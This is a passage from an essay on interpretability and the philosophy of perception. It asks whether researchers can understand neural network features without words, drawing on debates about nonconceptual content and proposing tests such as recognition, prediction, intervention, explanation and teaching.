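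They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new data, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that the kind of interpretability research they describe couldn't succeed if the conjecture were false. That gives researchers a reason to work as though it were true, but it isn't evidence that it is.

### More shades than concepts

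If people can see more than they have concepts for, some of what they learn from a picture may be impossible to state. Gareth Evans argued that they can in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), where he doubted that anyone has as many colour concepts as there are shades she can tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) gives the example of two very similar paint chips, red27 and red29. A person who isn't a colour expert can see that they differ, but the only concept she has for either is "red".

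Philosophers call such content nonconceptual, meaning that someone can represent the world this way without having the concepts needed to specify how she represents it. Kelly, in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?*, quotes Evans's remark that the content of a simple photograph "can be specified conceptually only with some loss".

John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that Evans had considered only general concepts, such as "red" and "green". A person can also look at a chip and think "that shade". This is a demonstrative concept, which picks something out by pointing at it, and it is as precise as her experience because the chip supplies the detail. McDowell also wanted experience to be conceptual because he thought an experience could justify a belief only if both had conceptual content.

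If McDowell is right, a set of exemplars can be part of a statement. A researcher can point at twelve photographs and say "the unit responds to that texture". Her statement is true or false, and she can know which, even though English has no word for the texture. The propositional view would then cover much of what people learn from pictures.

The general word in such a phrase contributes to its meaning. Critics pointed out that "that shade" requires the concept of a shade, which someone could lack and still see the colour. McDowell later preferred phrases such as "coloured thus" (Bermúdez and Cahen, 2024, *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*). When a researcher says a unit responds to "that texture", the word "texture" is a hypothesis about the unit. By using it, she tells her colleagues to ignore the shapes and colours in the photographs, which helps them if the unit does respond to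 texture and misleads them if it doesn't.

### Recognising the shade again

McDowell accepted that a person has a concept of a shade only if she can still think about it, at least for a short time, after the sample is gone. In *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001), Sean Kelly based an objection on this requirement, which he called the re-identification condition. It says that a person has a demonstrative concept of something only if she can reliably recognise it when she meets it again.

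Kelly supports the condition with a thought experiment. A man sees a triangle on his left and a square on his right, and consistently says that their shapes are different. He then sees the same triangle ten more times. Asked each time whether it is the shape he saw on his left, he says yes five times and no five times. He can tell the two shapes apart, but Kelly thinks we couldn't credit him with the concept "that shape".

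People may see the difference between two close shades of colour, red27 and red29, while both chips are in front of them, then be unable to say a moment later which one they are looking at. If so, they see shades for which they lack even a demonstrative concept. Kelly says it is at best an empirical question whether people can re-identify the shades they experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that people's memory for shades is coarser than their ability to tell them apart.

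McDowell's defenders can deny that the condition is necessary, as Philippe Chuard does in *Demonstrative Concepts Without Re-Identification*. It helps their case that, as Kelly himself mentions, someone looking at a colour can already think that it is darker than a certain apple and lighter than a red wine. She can therefore relate the colour to other things, which is much of what people want from a concept, even if she forgets the colour as soon as she looks away.

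Other critics object that a person must see a shade before she can point to it, so pointing can't explain how she sees it. Bill Brewer, who shares McDowell's view, answers that seeing the shade and having the demonstrative thought are the same event. The dispute is still open. But even if people can always form a demonstrative concept of what they see, it wouldn't follow that they need one to see it.

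Kelly's condition is a useful test of learning, whether or not it is right about concepts. In the experiments by Laina and colleagues and by Borowski and colleagues, the reference pictures stayed in view, so participants could score well by comparing pictures, even if they remembered nothing afterwards. Rosedahl and colleagues' students had to remember what they learned from one disc to the next, and the grandmasters attempted new puzzles after their lesson. A researcher could apply the test to image clusters by removing the ten pictures, waiting a minute and then showing the new pairs. If people's scores fell to chance, they had compared the pictures without learning a category.

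Content can be nonconceptual for the system that represents it even when researchers can put it into words. Theories of vision describe early stages of processing in terms of "zero-crossings", a technical notion that helps to locate edges. On these theories, people's visual systems represent zero-crossings. Most people have never heard of them, so the content is nonconceptual for them, but vision scientists can state it exactly. Similarly, a network with no concepts could represent a change from fine to coarse detail, and researchers could still describe it in a sentence. Evans's argument is more relevant to the researcher than to the network, because she may see more in a set of exemplars than she has concepts for.

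### Pictures and maps are not sentences

Jerry Fodor compared pictures and sentences by how their parts represent things. However you cut up a photograph of a dog, each piece is a picture of part of the scene. If you cut "the dog chased a cat" at random, you may get "dog chased a", which doesn't stand for any part of what happened. Fodor called representations like the photograph iconic and those like the sentence discursive, and he thought the early stages of vision use iconic ones.

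*Object individuation by iconic content* (Raftopoulos, 2020) explains that for Fodor, an iconic representation can't by itself pick out individual objects. A photograph records light and dark at every point, but that record doesn't settle whether it shows one rabbit or a collection of rabbit parts. This limitation helps explain why exemplars leave a unit's meaning open. The viewer has to divide each scene into things and properties, and she may do so differently from the network.

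Pictures can still give people reasons. Heck (2007), in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, accepts for the sake of argument that both of Fodor's formats exist, but denies that every state involved in reasoning must be conceptual. On this view, a perception can support a belief even though the two have different kinds of content. A researcher could therefore be justified in believing something about a unit because of how its exemplars look to her, before she has found words for it.

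Maps are a harder case because, like languages, they have rules for combining symbols. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, Camp grants that a very long sentence could, in a weak sense, contain everything in a map. It would give the colour of every tiny square of the map, and someone could redraw the map from it. But she thinks a representation's format depends on how people get information out of it and on what happens when they change part of it.

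Sentences have a hierarchy. In "the church is old", one part names a thing and the other describes it, and the whole sentence can become part of a longer one, such as "if the church is old, the roof may leak". Camp argues that a map has no such hierarchy. Its symbols represent things together, through their positions relative to one another.

Suppose a map shows ten towns. Listing the distances between them would take 45 sentences, one for each pair. If a surveyor discovers that one town is in the wrong place, she has to correct nine of those sentences, and if she misses one, the list may contradict itself. On the map, she moves one dot and all nine distances change together. But some information is easy to write and hard to draw, such as that a missing hiker is either at the lake or in the forest.

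Larkin and Simon's distinction between having the same information and being equally easy to use explains part of this. Camp adds that the difference comes from how maps and sentences are built, not just from neat layout. Someone who understands the weekday circle through a drawing can therefore see at once what follows from a change, while someone reading a list would have to start again from the beginning.

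### Five things a person might be able to do

The propositional and ability views are easier to compare with evidence if we divide understanding into separate achievements. A person who understands a representation might be able to do any of the following:

- recognise new cases, including hard negatives, without the original examples in view;
- predict what the model will do, without running it;
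- intervene successfully, by choosing a change inside the model that has the effect she intended;
- explain why the representation takes the form it does;
- pass the grasp on to someone else, who can then do some of these things too.

A person can have one kind of understanding without another. A researcher can successfully intervene on a model by using a function vector to make it name capital cities, without knowing why the vector consists of those numbers. A teacher can pass on a category by handing over a well-chosen album that she doesn't understand herself.

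The table applies the five achievements to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Recognising new cases | Predicting the model | Intervening | Explaining the form | Passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image clusters | People did well except against the nearest cluster | Nobody tested what else the network does with a cluster | Nobody tried | Researchers suspect only that the methods made too many clusters | Written descriptions usually worked |
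| Curve detectors | A researcher's blind sorting matched strong activations | Plots show the response at each orientation | Hand-built units behaved much like the originals | The weights reveal how the units detect curves | Nobody tested whether readers learn from the drawings |
| Weekday circle | A point's angle shows its day | The circle fits correct answers better than mistakes | Moving a point changed the answer | Word statistics can produce such a circle | Nobody tested whether a drawing helps |
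| Chess concepts | Nobody tested look-alike positions | Grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move more often after a lesson | The grandmasters only solved puzzles | The researchers' description fits a lot of good chess | Puzzles seemed to work, but without a control group |
| V4 neurons | Nobody tested people | Pictures made from descriptions drove most modelled neurons to extremes | Researchers changed the pictures, not the neurons | The descriptions leave this open | Image generators could use the descriptions |

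Curve detectors come closest to a full row. They are also easy to name, but the tests that filled the row don't depend on the name, since they would work for any shape researchers could draw.

The chess concepts are much harder to name, and they show almost the opposite pattern. People seem to have learned something from them, but nobody can explain what they are or why AlphaZero represents them as it does. This may be because a researcher can't vary a concept on purpose until she has some idea of what it is. Learning from demonstrations might give her that idea, so the people who learn a wordless concept best may be the ones who can help explain it.

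Of the abilities that make up understanding, explanation seems to depend most on language. Karkada and colleagues' account of why calendar words form a circle is a mathematical proof, which would be hard to give by pointing. But an explanation can use words without having a word for what is represented. A researcher could point to three drawings and say "the network detects this shape by combining those two". Her listeners would need to understand the sentence, but they would also need to see the drawings to know which shapes she meant.

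### Is recognition only familiarity?

In 1964, the American judge Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography but wrote that he knew it when he saw it. An obvious objection to wordless understanding is that such recognition shows only familiarity. A doorman may recognise every resident of a building without knowing who they are or what they do. Likewise, someone who can sort a network's images may know only what the images in each group look like.

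Better recognition doesn't answer this objection. A doorman who can tell identical twins apart knows their faces very well, but he still doesn't know who they are. Hard negatives can show that a person has learned the right category, which is worth knowing. But a second network could learn the same category and pass the same test without helping anyone understand the first network.

Prediction is a better answer if it covers changes the person hasn't seen before. Suppose a delivery drone has a unit that is active over certain patches of ground, and nobody can say what those patches have in common. A pilot who has studied photographs of the patches can recognise them by how they look. If she can also predict that the drone won't land in a particular field, but would land if someone covered the north corner with a sheet, she also knows what in the scene matters and how the drone responds to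 it.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues ran roughly this test by covering parts of photographs, and the results support the objection. Exemplars helped people much less in that test than in choosing between two whole photographs, so much of their success at recognition probably came from familiarity with the kind of photograph that activates a unit.

A successful intervention would be stronger evidence, if the person chose it herself. If the pilot could pick which of several internal activations to raise to make the drone avoid a new kind of field, it would be hard to say that she was only familiar with the pictures. She would have to choose before seeing any results, since otherwise she might find the right activation by trying them all.

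An explanation of why the network represents the patches as it does would also answer the objection, but it is too much to require. Most people understand what a volleyball game is without knowing how a brain or a network detects one. Similarly, a person who can recognise a wordless category and predict what follows from it may understand its content equally well without knowing how the network computes it.

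Successfully teaching someone else to understand a representation is mixed evidence that the teacher understands it. The learner may only have become familiar with it by looking through the same album as the teacher. A teacher who can correct a particular mistake gives stronger evidence. The chick sexer Heimer Carlson did something similar when he circled the part of each photograph that mattered, showing Biederman and Shiffrar where to look.

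A researcher could test this kind of teaching without words. People who had learned an image cluster would choose photographs of five members and five non-members for a beginner, and circle whatever they liked. Other beginners would get five random members and five random non-members, with circles drawn by someone who had never studied the cluster. If the first group of beginners did better on non-members that closely resemble members, their teachers knew which differences mattered, even if they couldn't name any of them.
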